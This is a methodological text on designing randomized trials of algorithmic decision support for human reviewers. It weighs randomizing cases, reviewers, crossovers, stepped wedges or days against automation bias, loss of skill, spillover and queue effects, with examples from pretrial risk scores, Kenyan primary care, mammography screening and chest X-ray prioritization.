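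A clerk numbered each case as it entered the system. Court staff calculated scores for every case but gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. The main risk of an even/odd rule is that someone will time a filing to get or avoid a score. Prosecutors could not do this because only the clerk knew the numbers of pending cases. A benefits agency whose staff register their own cases would not have this protection.

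The court assigned cases this way for about 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published results are interim and cover 1,891 first arrests from the first 12 months, with a year of follow-up for each. The figures below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues report.

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
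| Cash bail up to $1,000 | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Cash bail above $1,000 | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |
| Missed a court date | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New crime | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent crime | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

The score hardly changed how often the judge set bail. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men whom the analysis classed as risky, but Imai and colleagues treat these results as only suggestive. The judge did pay some attention to the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0).

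It is harder to measure whether the decisions improved. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether the person would have committed a crime after an unconditional release. Randomizing cases solves part of this problem. People who would not have offended after such a release get either a signature bond, which is right, or bail, which is unnecessary. Because cases are assigned at random, these people make up the same share of both arms, apart from chance differences. So if the share of people who got a signature bond and did not offend is one point higher in one arm, the share with unnecessary bail must be one point lower, although no one can observe it directly.

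In the interim counts, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) got a signature bond and committed no new crime when the score was hidden from the judge, against 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge saw it. Unnecessary bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points. The share of people who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Together, these changes reduced wrong decisions by just under 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 2025 analysis, which used slightly updated data and adjusted for the features of the cases, also found no significant improvement. It estimated that following the recommendation in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. That estimate is a range because the trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone.

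### Testing for spillover, and what the test misses

All these results assume no contamination between cases. Restricting the data to first arrests helps only with contamination between one person's first and second cases. Judges may still be influenced by their memory of other people's cases, so Imai and colleagues also tested for spillover from earlier cases.

The judge had made the decisions on 274 hearing dates. The researchers numbered the dates in order, kept the real assignments on even-numbered dates and repeatedly redrew those on odd-numbered dates at random. After each redraw, they measured how strongly decisions on the even-numbered dates were linked to the share of cases with a score on the previous date. If earlier scores affect later decisions, the link should be stronger with the real assignments than with nearly all the random ones. But 71% of the redrawn assignments gave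 a link at least as strong (p = 0.71).

Imai and colleagues urge caution because the test could detect only a large effect. In their simulations, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the odds of a harsher decision were 2.72 times as high after a date when every case had a score as after a date when none did. For a judge who sets cash bail in 25% of cases, this would mean a rise to about 48%. The judge decided about seven cases per date, but the data also lack their order within each date, so the test could not show whether the score in one case affected the decision in the next.

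Raji and Liu object that even a more powerful test of this type would miss the effect that worries them. The test redraws which earlier cases had scores, but the proportion with scores still settles near one half. After 500 cases, it typically differs from one half by about 2 percentage points. If the judge's trust depends on this proportion, a difference that small would change the probability of following a recommendation by less than 1 percentage point in the model described below. The judge would decide every case after seeing scores in about half of past cases, so comparing those cases could not show how a judge who always saw scores would decide.

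The objection holds for effects of long-run average exposure. Short-lived effects, such as a judge relying more on the scores after a day with many of them, would vary from date to date, so the test could detect them if they were large. The result is therefore weak evidence against large day-to-day carryover, but it doesn't show whether half and full exposure have different effects. Measuring that difference would require a trial in which some judges see scores more often than others.

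### How large the bias could be

Raji and Liu's model of two identical judges gives a sense of the size. In that model, a judge follows a conflicting recommendation with probability b + a × s, where s is the share of past cases with a recommendation. Let d be the share of cases in which following the recommendation would change the judge's decision, with every change in the same direction, say from release to bail. The effect of showing recommendations is then

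$$\text{effect}(s) = d\,(b + a s)$$

Suppose b = 0.3 and a = 0.4, as before, and d = 0.2. If the trial randomizes cases, s = 0.5 and the effect is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.10. If it randomizes judges, s = 1 for the judge who sees recommendations and the effect is 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.14. The effects differ by ad/2, or 4 percentage points, even if both designs show recommendations on the same cases.

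The bias reverses in the model where high-risk warnings make judges less responsive. The probability of following a recommendation is then b − a × γ × s, where γ is the share of cases that the algorithm marks as high-risk. With γ = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, randomizing cases gives 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.04, while full exposure gives 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.02, so the case-randomized trial would estimate twice the true effect. Raji and Liu's third model replaces γ with the algorithm's error rate, because each visible mistake reduces judges' trust in the algorithm. At an error rate of 13%, randomizing cases gives 0.055 and full exposure gives 0.050. This bias is small because judges seldom see a mistake.

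| What changes the judge's reliance | Case-randomized trial | Full exposure |
|---|---|---|
| It grows with exposure | 10.0 points | 14.0 points |
| It falls with high-risk warnings | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| It falls with visible errors | 5.5 points | 5.0 points |

Raji and Liu also applied the exposure model to the Dane County cases, which they reassigned to simulated judges. Giving one judge all the scored cases instead of splitting them evenly changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The data include only 154 non-white women, so the estimate that changed tenfold may have been very small to begin with. Raji and Liu also had to assume that the judge would have made the same decisions without the score, even in cases where the judge had seen it.

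These models describe how often decisions change. Wang and Baiocchi ask how often decisions are right, which is what an agency cares about. For a yes-or-no decision, let μ be the algorithm's accuracy and Q the probability that the reviewer's decision matches the recommendation. If Q doesn't depend on whether the recommendation is right, the reviewer is right with probability

$$\mu Q + (1-\mu)(1-Q) = (1-\mu) + (2\mu - 1)\,Q$$

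Each extra point of agreement therefore adds 2μ − 1 points of accuracy. Under growing automation bias, a recommendation raises agreement by a fixed amount c plus β times the reviewer's recent exposure. In a long trial that shows recommendations on a share p of cases, average exposure settles at p. Under full deployment it settles at 1. The trial finds an effect of (2μ − 1)(c + βp), while the full-deployment effect is (2μ − 1)(c + β). Subtracting gives

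$$\text{bias} = -(1-p)(2\mu-1)\,\beta$$

With p = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.04. If c = 0.05, the trial's estimate would be that recommendations raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, but full deployment would raise it by 12.

Automation bias improves decisions in this model because the reviewers agree with wrong recommendations as readily as with right ones, so copying an algorithm that is right 90% of the time can only help. Such reviewers can never be more accurate than the algorithm, so the model does not fit the example agency, whose reviewers are. If reviewers already accept nearly all the right recommendations, any further reliance must come from accepting wrong ones. Full deployment would then be worse than the trial suggests, and the bias in the trial's estimate would have the opposite sign.

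Wang and Baiocchi's other two models show that the size and sign of the bias depend on how reviewers are assumed to behave. If reviewers gradually learn to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the long-run bias is −(1 − p)β, or −5 points with the same numbers, whatever the algorithm's accuracy. If they rely on the algorithm less each time they see it make a mistake (β = −0.1), the bias is +0.4 points. No study has measured β for caseworkers, so these results show a plausible range for the bias but cannot be used to correct the estimate from a real trial.

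According to the formula, the bias is small if reviewers see recommendations on most cases. Raising p to 0.9 reduces it from 4 points to 0.8, but the unassisted arm becomes so small that the trial needs about 2.8 times as many cases for the same precision. The bias is also small if exposure barely changes behaviour (β is close to zero), and it is smaller in a short trial because exposure has had little time to build up. If exposure fades by 1% with each case, the bias is 0.5 points after 28 decisions per reviewer and 3.5 points after 800. But the shorter trial looks better only because it estimates a different effect, the one over the first 28 decisions.

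### What blinding can do

Reviewers who don't know which arm a case is in cannot treat the arms differently on purpose. Comparison B cannot hide the arm, because reviewers can see whether the screen shows a recommendation. A trial can hide it if every case comes with a draft decision in the same format and the source of the draft is randomized. A 2023 trial in *Nature* by He and colleagues used this design. Cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart ultrasounds without knowing whether an AI program or an ultrasound technician had made them. An agency could do the same with drafts by the algorithm and by junior caseworkers.

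Such a trial compares two sources of drafts under human review, but it does not show whether review is worth having. The agency has to remove clues to each draft's source, such as the algorithm's standard phrases or instant replies. It can check whether this worked by asking reviewers to guess the source of each draft.

Blinding stops reviewers from trusting one source more than the other, but it doesn't stop them from adjusting to the overall error rate. Suppose the algorithm's drafts contain 5% errors and the caseworkers' drafts 15%. Reviewers who see equal numbers of both will find errors in about 10% of drafts and may check every draft as carefully as that rate seems to require. If the agency used the algorithm for every draft, reviewers would find half as many errors and might check less carefully. The blinded trial would then overstate how many of the algorithm's mistakes they would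 catch.

Blinding people other than the reviewers is easier and nearly always worthwhile. Neither the auditors who judge whether a decision was right nor the people it affects should know which arm the case was in. The Dane County analysis assumes that the score could affect an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption might have failed if a judge mentioned the score in court.

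### When randomizing cases is sound

In comparison A, randomizing cases is sound if the agency keeps reviewers' time per case the same as under full review. It can do this by having reviewers decide every case and ignoring their decisions in the automated-only arm. The ignored decisions take time, but they also show what the reviewers would have decided in those cases.

In comparison B, the choice of unit depends on whether exposure changes reviewers' reliance on the algorithm and their unassisted work. A designer who expects some change can still randomize cases if the resulting bias is smaller than the noise this avoids. In the example agency, randomizing reviewers adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Randomizing cases removes that noise, so it gives the lower total error from bias and noise as long as its bias stays below about 1.2 points. In Wang and Baiocchi's automation-bias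 model with μ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this requires a β below 0.03, meaning that full exposure raises agreement with the algorithm by less than 3 points beyond its immediate effect. At β = 0.1 the bias is 4 points, and the agency would do better to randomize reviewers.

Wang and Baiocchi's simulations are more favorable to randomizing cases. They compare a case-randomized trial with a design in which some reviewers start or stop using the algorithm partway through. Under growing automation bias, the case-randomized trial had the lower total error until the number of reviewers reached about 3,700 for β = 0.05, 830 for β = 0.1 and 175 for β = 0.2. Few agencies have that many reviewers. But when the simulations held the number of reviewers fixed and lengthened the trial, the case-randomized trial lost its advantage after about 19 decisions per reviewer for β = 0.1 and after only 4 for β = 0.2. The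 agency's reviewers make 800 decisions each, so noise would be small relative to the bias.

Randomizing cases is also the obvious choice when the outcome is so rare that a trial needs a very large sample. A recent example is the Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening found 80.5% of cancers when radiologists used AI, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each mammogram without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. In the interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

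Contamination could affect these figures more if the same radiologists read mammograms for both arms. In that case, spending extra time on the mammograms without AI would make AI's benefit look smaller than it is, and being less alert when reading them would make it look larger.

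## Randomizing reviewers

The parallel design randomly assigns 12 of the agency's 24 reviewers to each arm for all 20 days. Under comparison B, 12 people see a recommendation on every case and 12 see none. If assisted reviewers come to trust the algorithm too much, or lose practice at judging claims alone, this affects only other assisted cases. The reviewers who get recommendations also keep the time they save. The two groups therefore work much as the whole staff would if the agency used the software for every case or for none, which are the two situations the full-deployment effect compares.

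van Stiphout, Zwart-van Rijkom and colleagues (2015), in *MEDUCATE trial*, gave a similar reason for randomizing doctors in a Dutch trial of training in medication software. A doctor who has learned a new technique, they argue, cannot easily go back to the old one "at the toss of a coin".

Under comparison A, a reviewer's whole queue is either reviewed or released. Twelve reviewers decide their usual 40 cases a day, and the other 12 do other work. The first 12 have no more time per case than usual, so the trial should find the true gap of 3 points between review and the algorithm. Randomizing cases gave a gap of 5 points because it halved reviewers' load. Randomizing reviewers loses this advantage if the other 12 help their colleagues.

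If the agency assigns cases to reviewers at random, this version of comparison A is equivalent to randomizing cases and cutting the review staff in the same proportion. Differences in skill affect it less than they affect comparison B, because no reviewer's skill affects the released cases. If the agency only wants to know about its own 24 people, the result still depends on which 12 of them happen to do the reviewing. With a standard deviation of 3 points between reviewers, that chance selection moves the result by about 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 in comparison B.

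### Setting up the parallel design

The agency first has to assign cases to reviewers at random. If managers choose who gets which claim, they can send harder claims to reviewers who have the software, and later adjustment can't fully correct the resulting bias. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a reporting guideline, warns of a similar bias in medicine, where randomizing groups of patients can make it easier for staff to recruit selectively. If only some reviewers can handle certain claims, such as disability cases, the agency should assign those claims at random among those reviewers and split the reviewers between the trial arms.

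The agency should then match reviewers on their past error rates. Within each office, the statistician ranks the six reviewers, pairs neighbours in the ranking, and randomly gives the software to one member of each pair. Matching helps more when the agency knows the past rates more precisely. If auditors have checked 100 old decisions per reviewer, half of the variance in the measured rates is due to chance, and matching reduces the noise from skill differences from 1.2 points to about 0.9. With 800 checked decisions, the noise falls to about 0.4. Both figures assume that reviewers' accuracy is stable and that the pairs match closely.

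Each reviewer's arm should be tied to their login, so that it stays the same when they change desks, shifts or offices. Anyone who joins during the trial should be randomized to an arm or excluded from the trial. If managers instead place newcomers wherever staff are short, one arm may end up with most of the beginners.

The agency should set rules for leave and transfers before the trial starts. A colleague from the same arm should cover for an absent reviewer, and each case should count in the arm of the reviewer first assigned to it, even if someone else decides it. If one of 12 reviewers is away, the other 11 each get about 44 cases a day instead of 40. The agency should also record why people leave the trial. A retirement does little harm to the comparison, but if reviewers who dislike the software ask to move, those who remain in the assisted arm will be unusually keen on it.

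### What still passes between reviewers

Colleagues can still tell one another what the software tends to flag, and reviewers who share a queue can affect one another's caseload. Suppose 24 reviewers, half of them assisted by the software, take 960 cases a day from a common queue, and a recommendation cuts the time per case from 12 minutes to 8. Each assisted reviewer then handles 48 cases and each unassisted reviewer 32, and everybody finishes in less than six and a half hours. The software therefore frees up time for the unassisted reviewers too, and claimants in both arms wait less, so comparing waiting times between the arms does not show the reduction. Giving each reviewer a separate queue with a fixed 40 cases prevents this.

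Separate queues don't help if the reviewers share another scarce resource. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of recommendations that send more patients to intensive care, which leaves fewer beds for the other arm's patients. In the benefits agency, that resource could be a small fraud team. If the software leads assisted reviewers to refer more claims, unassisted reviewers' referrals will wait longer. Where such effects are strong, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomizing whole groups of decision-makers, using groups that are unlikely to affect one another.

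### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial of this kind at Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. An AI tool in the clinics' record system reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it finds a problem. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinicians to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and each clinician stayed in the same arm across all shifts. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them.

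Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted arm and 2.0% in the control arm. Failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or came to harm. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit.

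The tool looks slightly worse in the raw figures and slightly better after adjustment. A likely reason is that the arms were uneven in size within clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did. The statistician had randomized clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight. Pairing them within each clinic would have kept the arms more even, although clinicians who see many patients can still unbalance them.

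Agweyu and colleagues rejected randomization by patient because switching clinicians between having the tool and not having it would cause contamination. They considered contamination between clinicians unlikely, since each works alone in a consulting room and only the assisted clinicians' logins opened the tool. But a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access and led to 45 recorded violations. The researchers also accept that clinicians in the same building may have exchanged ideas, which they expect would shrink the difference between the arms.

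A larger source of contamination may have come before the trial. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe an earlier rollout in 15 of the same clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had the tool from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The trial began enrolling patients four days later. During the rollout, the share of assisted visits that initially drew a red signal fell from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. If the trial's randomization put some of these clinicians in the control arm, that arm did not show how clinicians work when they have never had the tool. Penda had also offered an earlier version on request since February 2024. An agency that pilots its software should therefore record who used it, and either leave those reviewers out of the trial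 or split them evenly between the arms.

The unclear result may have causes other than contamination. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Of 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 and partly followed it in 573. In the rollout, managers coached the assisted clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved, but the trial added no such incentives. Physicians who graded a sample of visits from the rollout without knowing the arm found 13% fewer treatment errors among assisted clinicians, whereas the trial measured what happened to patients.

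The rollout also shows how useful it is to run the algorithm silently in the control arm. Penda logged the alerts that unassisted clinicians would have seen, so managers could compare the two groups. After a month, assisted clinicians were leaving red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than unassisted clinicians, and managers learned from this that many of the assisted clinicians were ignoring the tool.

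Randomizing the 103 clinicians did not keep every patient in one arm. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both arms, which happened mostly through routine events such as shift changes and follow-up reviews. They also excluded 570 patients whose clinician had not consented to take part. Visits that run across a shift change are probably longer and more complicated than others, so if the tool affects how long a visit takes, excluding them can make the arms differ. Counting each patient in the first clinician's arm avoids this problem.

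Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, so they needed 50% more patients than a trial that randomized patients individually. This implies that about 0.6% of the variance in outcomes lay between clinicians. The design effect grows with the number of cases per person, so it would be larger for the agency's reviewers, who decide 800 cases each.

### Letting each reviewer work in both arms

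In a crossover, every reviewer works in both arms, in random order. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* calls this a cluster crossover when each unit that switches arms comes with a group of people, as each reviewer does here. Twelve of the agency's reviewers could have recommendations for the first ten days and the other 12 for the last ten. Differences in skill between reviewers then largely cancel out, as they do when the agency randomizes cases.

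The saving can be large. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover can in theory match the precision of a parallel trial with half the participants, and fewer still because one person's results vary less than different people's. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect for the cluster version. With m cases per reviewer in each arm, it is

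$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC} - m\,\eta$$

The ICC is the correlation between two cases that the same reviewer decides in the same period, and η is the correlation between two that the reviewer decides in different periods. For the agency, the ICC is 0.01, because the variance between reviewers is 0.0009 (a standard deviation of 3 percentage points) and the variance of a single decision with a 10% chance of error is 0.09. If reviewers' strengths persist fairly well, so that η is 0.008, the design effect with m = 400 is 1.8, compared with 9.0 for the parallel design. The difference in error rate between the arms then has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points in the crossover trial and 1.3 in the parallel trial.

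The drawback is that half the reviewers work without the algorithm after working with it. The table shows the possible effects, using the invented accuracy figures from the section on workload, trust and skill.

| Order | Days 1 to 10 | Days 11 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted first | 91% with the algorithm | 86% without it |
| Unassisted first | 90% without the algorithm | 91% with it |

Assisted work averages 91% and unassisted work 88%, so the crossover finds a gain of 3 points, but the full-deployment effect is 1 point. In general, the crossover estimate equals the full-deployment effect minus half the skilling effect. Here the skilling effect is −4 points, so the estimate is 2 points too high. If reviewers instead learned from the algorithm and kept what they had learned, their unassisted work would look too good and the crossover would understate the benefit. The same thing happens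 in drug trials when patients take the active drug first and still feel better during the placebo period.

In this example, the first ten days alone give the right answer, 91% against 90%, but using only those days leaves a parallel trial of half the length. A preliminary test for carryover is a weak basis for keeping all 20 days. It compares the unassisted work of the 12 reviewers who had the algorithm earlier with that of the 12 who had not, so it includes the differences between reviewers that the crossover was meant to remove. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points, and could miss most smaller ones. The two groups also do their unassisted work in different weeks, so a change in the mix of claims can look like carryover or hide it.

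### Why a washout may not help

Trialists usually deal with carryover by adding a washout, a gap between the two arms during which the earlier arm's influence is meant to fade. This works for a drug that leaves the body at a known rate, but no one knows how fast the influence fades for reviewers. For a reviewer who decides 200 cases a week, a week's washout leaves 13% of Wang and Baiocchi's running score of past exposure if the score shrinks by 1% with each unassisted case, and 82% if it shrinks by 0.1%.

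Because a lost skill returns only with practice, reviewers should spend the washout deciding cases without the algorithm. They may retain what they learned from the recommendations, however long the washout lasts. There is too little evidence to set its length, and in each week of washout the agency has to process 4,800 cases that it cannot use in the trial.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends that researchers justify the crossover, state the number and length of the periods and the length of any washout, and discuss carryover. An agency could write down these items before the trial. If it can't explain why reviewers would return to their usual unassisted behavior after the washout, it should use the parallel design.

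The crossover is safer in comparison A. Every queue is reviewed for ten days and released for ten, so all 24 reviewers contribute to the review arm while their load stays at 40 cases a day. Reviewers' habits can't affect the released cases, because a fixed algorithm decides them. Carryover can come only from a backlog or from reviewers who are out of practice when they return. Leaving their first few days of ordinary work out of the analysis should remove most of the effect of being out of practice.

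### Starting and stopping at staggered times

Neither the parallel design nor the crossover measures all four effects of assistance that Wang and Baiocchi define. The parallel design measures the full-deployment effect but can't separate the part that appears at first use from the part that comes through habit. To measure all four effects, they propose a stepped double wedge, which randomly assigns each reviewer one of four kinds of schedule: always assisted, never assisted, unassisted until a set time and assisted afterwards, or assisted until a set time and unassisted afterwards. An ordinary stepped wedge uses only the third kind, with staggered start times.

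Wang and Baiocchi treat each decision as a separate point in time. With T points, the design needs at least 2T reviewers to fill every schedule, so the agency, with 800 cases per reviewer, would need at least 1,600. The agency could step by week instead, but it would then measure the "immediate" effect over the whole first week of use. They also derive how many reviewers each schedule should get to minimize the largest possible total error across the four estimates. For 24 reviewers and four weeks, their formulas give these numbers after rounding.

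| Schedule | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| Never assisted | 4 |
| Always assisted | 4 |
| Assistance starts in week 2, 3 or 4 | 3, 3 and 3 |
| Assistance stops at the start of week 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 2 and 3 |

The analyst can use some reviewers in more than one role. Until week 4, reviewers who will lose the algorithm that week count as always assisted, and those who will get it that week count as never assisted.

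| Effect | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Full-deployment | 7 assisted every week so far | 7 never yet assisted |
| Immediate | 3 who start this week | 7 never yet assisted |
| Habituation | 7 assisted every week so far | 3 who start this week |
| Skilling | 2 who have just lost the algorithm | 7 never yet assisted |

These comparisons assume that reviewers do not react to a switch before it happens. Someone who knows that the software will be switched off on Monday may start practising without it the Thursday before, so the agency should not publish the schedule. Wang and Baiocchi suggest storing each person's schedule in the software, with a counter that advances at every case.

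The groups are so small that in week 3, differences in skill alone give the skilling comparison a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a real loss of 4 points could easily be mistaken for chance. The full-deployment comparison also weakens as the trial goes on because it excludes reviewers who have switched, leaving 19 of the 24 in week 2, 14 in week 3 and 8 in week 4. A parallel trial uses all 24 every week, and Wang and Baiocchi accept that it may be the better choice when there are few decision-makers.

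The simulations mentioned in the section on randomizing cases compared the double wedge with a case-randomized trial. The double wedge is unbiased but noisier, so it needs many reviewers to have the lower total error. The table adds the thresholds for the simulations' other two models of how reviewers adapt. The carryover coefficient is the absolute value of β in the earlier formulas.

| Size of the carryover coefficient | Reviewers agree more and more (automation bias) | Reviewers learn when to agree | Reviewers agree less after seeing mistakes |
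|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (weak) | 3,678 | 1,247 | Not reached |
| 0.1 (medium) | 833 | 260 | Not reached |
| 0.2 (strong) | 175 | Lower error at every size simulated | 5,827 |

Few real trials are this big. Among the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review that randomized decision-makers, the median number of decision-makers was about 100. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians from 16 clinics. If automation bias grows, trials of that size would have lower total error with case randomization than with the double wedge, even with strong carryover. A researcher may still choose the wedge to measure habituation or loss of skill, which a case-randomized trial cannot separate without strong assumptions.

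The thresholds do not apply to the parallel design, which keeps every reviewer in the main comparison. Suppose reviewers' error rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, each reviewer decides hundreds of cases, and reviewers do not influence one another. The parallel design then has a lower total error than randomizing cases if there are more than 36/b² reviewers, where b is the bias from randomizing cases, in percentage points. This means more than 9 reviewers for a bias of 2 points, 36 for 1 point, and 144 for half a point.

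An agency with 24 reviewers can still learn something about loss of skill from a parallel trial. For a fifth week, it could withdraw the recommendations from a random six of the 12 assisted reviewers and compare those six with the 12 who never had any. This would not change the main result from the first four weeks. Differences in skill between reviewers would still give the comparison a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so it would reveal a large loss of skill but not a small one.

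## Randomizing shifts or days, and when they are cleaner than cases

Giving each reviewer a separate queue keeps one arm's pace from affecting the other's, but it doesn't help when the intervention changes the queue itself, for example by moving urgent cases to the front. In that case, the agency can randomize whole days or shifts.

### Two flagged cases in a queue of ten

Suppose a reader starts the day with ten cases waiting and takes an hour to read each one. Software flags the fifth and sixth as urgent. If the reader ignores the flags, those two cases finish after 5 and 6 hours, a mean of 5.5. If the reader takes them first, they finish after 1 and 2 hours, a mean of 1.5. The full-deployment effect of prioritizing on their mean finishing time is therefore −4 hours.

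Now suppose a trial randomizes the two flagged cases and gives priority to one of them. That case finishes after 1 hour. Whichever case is the control finishes after 6 hours, because the priority case and the four unflagged cases at the front all come before it. The trial finds an effect of −5 hours. Each arm contributes half of the extra hour. The priority case finishes half an hour too early because it has no other priority case to compete with, and the control case finishes half an hour too late because the priority case always comes before it.

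The bias grows with the number of flags. The table also includes a version in which the software flags the fifth to eighth cases and the trial prioritizes two of them.

| Mean hours until flagged cases finish | Two flagged | Four flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for none | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Priority for all | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Full-deployment effect | −4 | −4 |
| Case-randomized trial: priority arm | 1 | 1.5 |
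| Case-randomized trial: control arm | 6 | 7.5 |
| Effect that the trial finds | −5 | −6 |

If the trial randomizes days instead, one rule applies to the whole queue each day, and comparing the two kinds of day gives −4. This works only if the reader clears the queue each day, because a queue that carries over to the next day can bring the bias back.

The mean finishing time of the eight unflagged cases rises from 5.5 hours to 6.5 when both flagged cases go first, because reordering a queue moves waiting from some cases to others without reducing the total. A trial that follows only flagged cases will miss this delay, so the agency should record waiting times for every case that arrives on a trial day.

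### Interventions that draw on scarce staff

A queue can also form behind the intervention. Suppose the agency's software advises reviewers to refer doubtful claims to a fraud specialist, who can examine 10 claims a day on average. If referrals arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a claim spends with the specialist, including the wait. With c for the specialist's daily capacity and r for the daily number of referrals, it is

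$$\text{average time in days} = \frac{1}{c - r}$$

If the software produced 9.5 referrals a day under full deployment, the average claim would take 1/0.5 = 2 working days. A trial that shows the advice on a random half of cases produces 4.75 referrals a day, and the average claim takes 1/5.25 = 0.19 days, or about an hour and a half. The trial would therefore understate the average time in use by a factor of about ten. Adding cases to such a trial without adding specialists improves precision, but it can also shrink the effect that the trial is meant to detect, because each extra referral slows down the others.

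Randomizing days is better here, but the result is still too favourable. On a day with the software, the specialist receives the full 9.5 referrals, so claims compete as they would under full deployment. But the specialist catches up on the days without it. A backlog averaging two days would take months of uninterrupted use to build, so it never develops in a trial that keeps switching.

### Other reasons to switch a whole office

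Some interventions change the pace of work. In the Bangladeshi eye clinic described earlier, other patients filled the places that the diagnostic program freed. If the clinic had randomized patients, some of the time saved in one arm would have gone to the other, and comparing the arms would have understated the gain. The clinic wanted to know how many visits its specialists could complete per hour, which it could measure only over a whole day.

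Other tools can only be turned on or off for everyone at once, so staff cannot change them between cases. Examples are a wall screen that ranks the day's claims and software that an administrator must reconfigure.

Randomizing shifts or days also suits work in which reviewers would otherwise compare cases across arms and try to decide them alike. Randomizing by day puts at least a night between cases from different arms.

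Slow changes in trust or skill, however, mostly persist overnight. In Raji and Liu's exposure model, reviewers will have seen recommendations on about half of their past cases whether the agency alternates arms by case or by day, so both trials would miss the full-deployment effect by the same amount. Randomizing by day is cleaner than randomizing by case for influences that fade overnight or within the first few cases of the morning, and for effects that operate through the day's workload.

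### LungIMPACT

General practitioners in England send patients for chest X-rays, which a radiologist or specially trained radiographer later reads. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial of software that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the reading list. Five hospital trusts took part between July 2023 and December 2024. Each had its own random schedule of weekdays on which the software sent an alert for every X-ray it classified as abnormal, and on other weekdays it sent none. Readers saw the AI's markings on both kinds of day, so the trial compared two reading orders, with AI and a human reader in both.

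The trusts took 97,731 X-rays. The researchers excluded 4,405 because of data problems or failures of the randomization, leaving 93,326, of which 45,987 came from days with prioritization. The ratio in the table compares the two arms' geometric means, which a few very long waits distort less than they distort ordinary means. A ratio below 1 means that prioritization was faster.

| Median time from X-ray to | Priority on | Priority off | Ratio (95% interval) |
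|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

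Reports came 13 hours sooner, but patients didn't get their CT scans or diagnoses measurably earlier, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ. Woznitza and colleagues think the reports were still too slow to change what happened next, perhaps because the trusts lacked the staff to report immediately and organise follow-up tests. In an earlier single-site trial that several of them worked on, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a CT scan. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although that trial included only 49 cancers. They know of one other randomized trial of AI prioritization for chest X-rays, the RADICAL trial in Glasgow.

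Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's protocol, *Impact of immediate AI enabled patient triage to chest CT* (2023), justifies randomizing days by citing earlier studies of the timing or order of X-ray reading that did the same, with the same staff reading everything as part of routine care. Woznitza and colleagues add that random days limit the influence of differences in staffing and capacity. The queue is a stronger reason than either, though it was not why the researchers chose days. If the trusts had randomized single X-rays, priority X-rays would have overtaken control X-rays on the same list all day.

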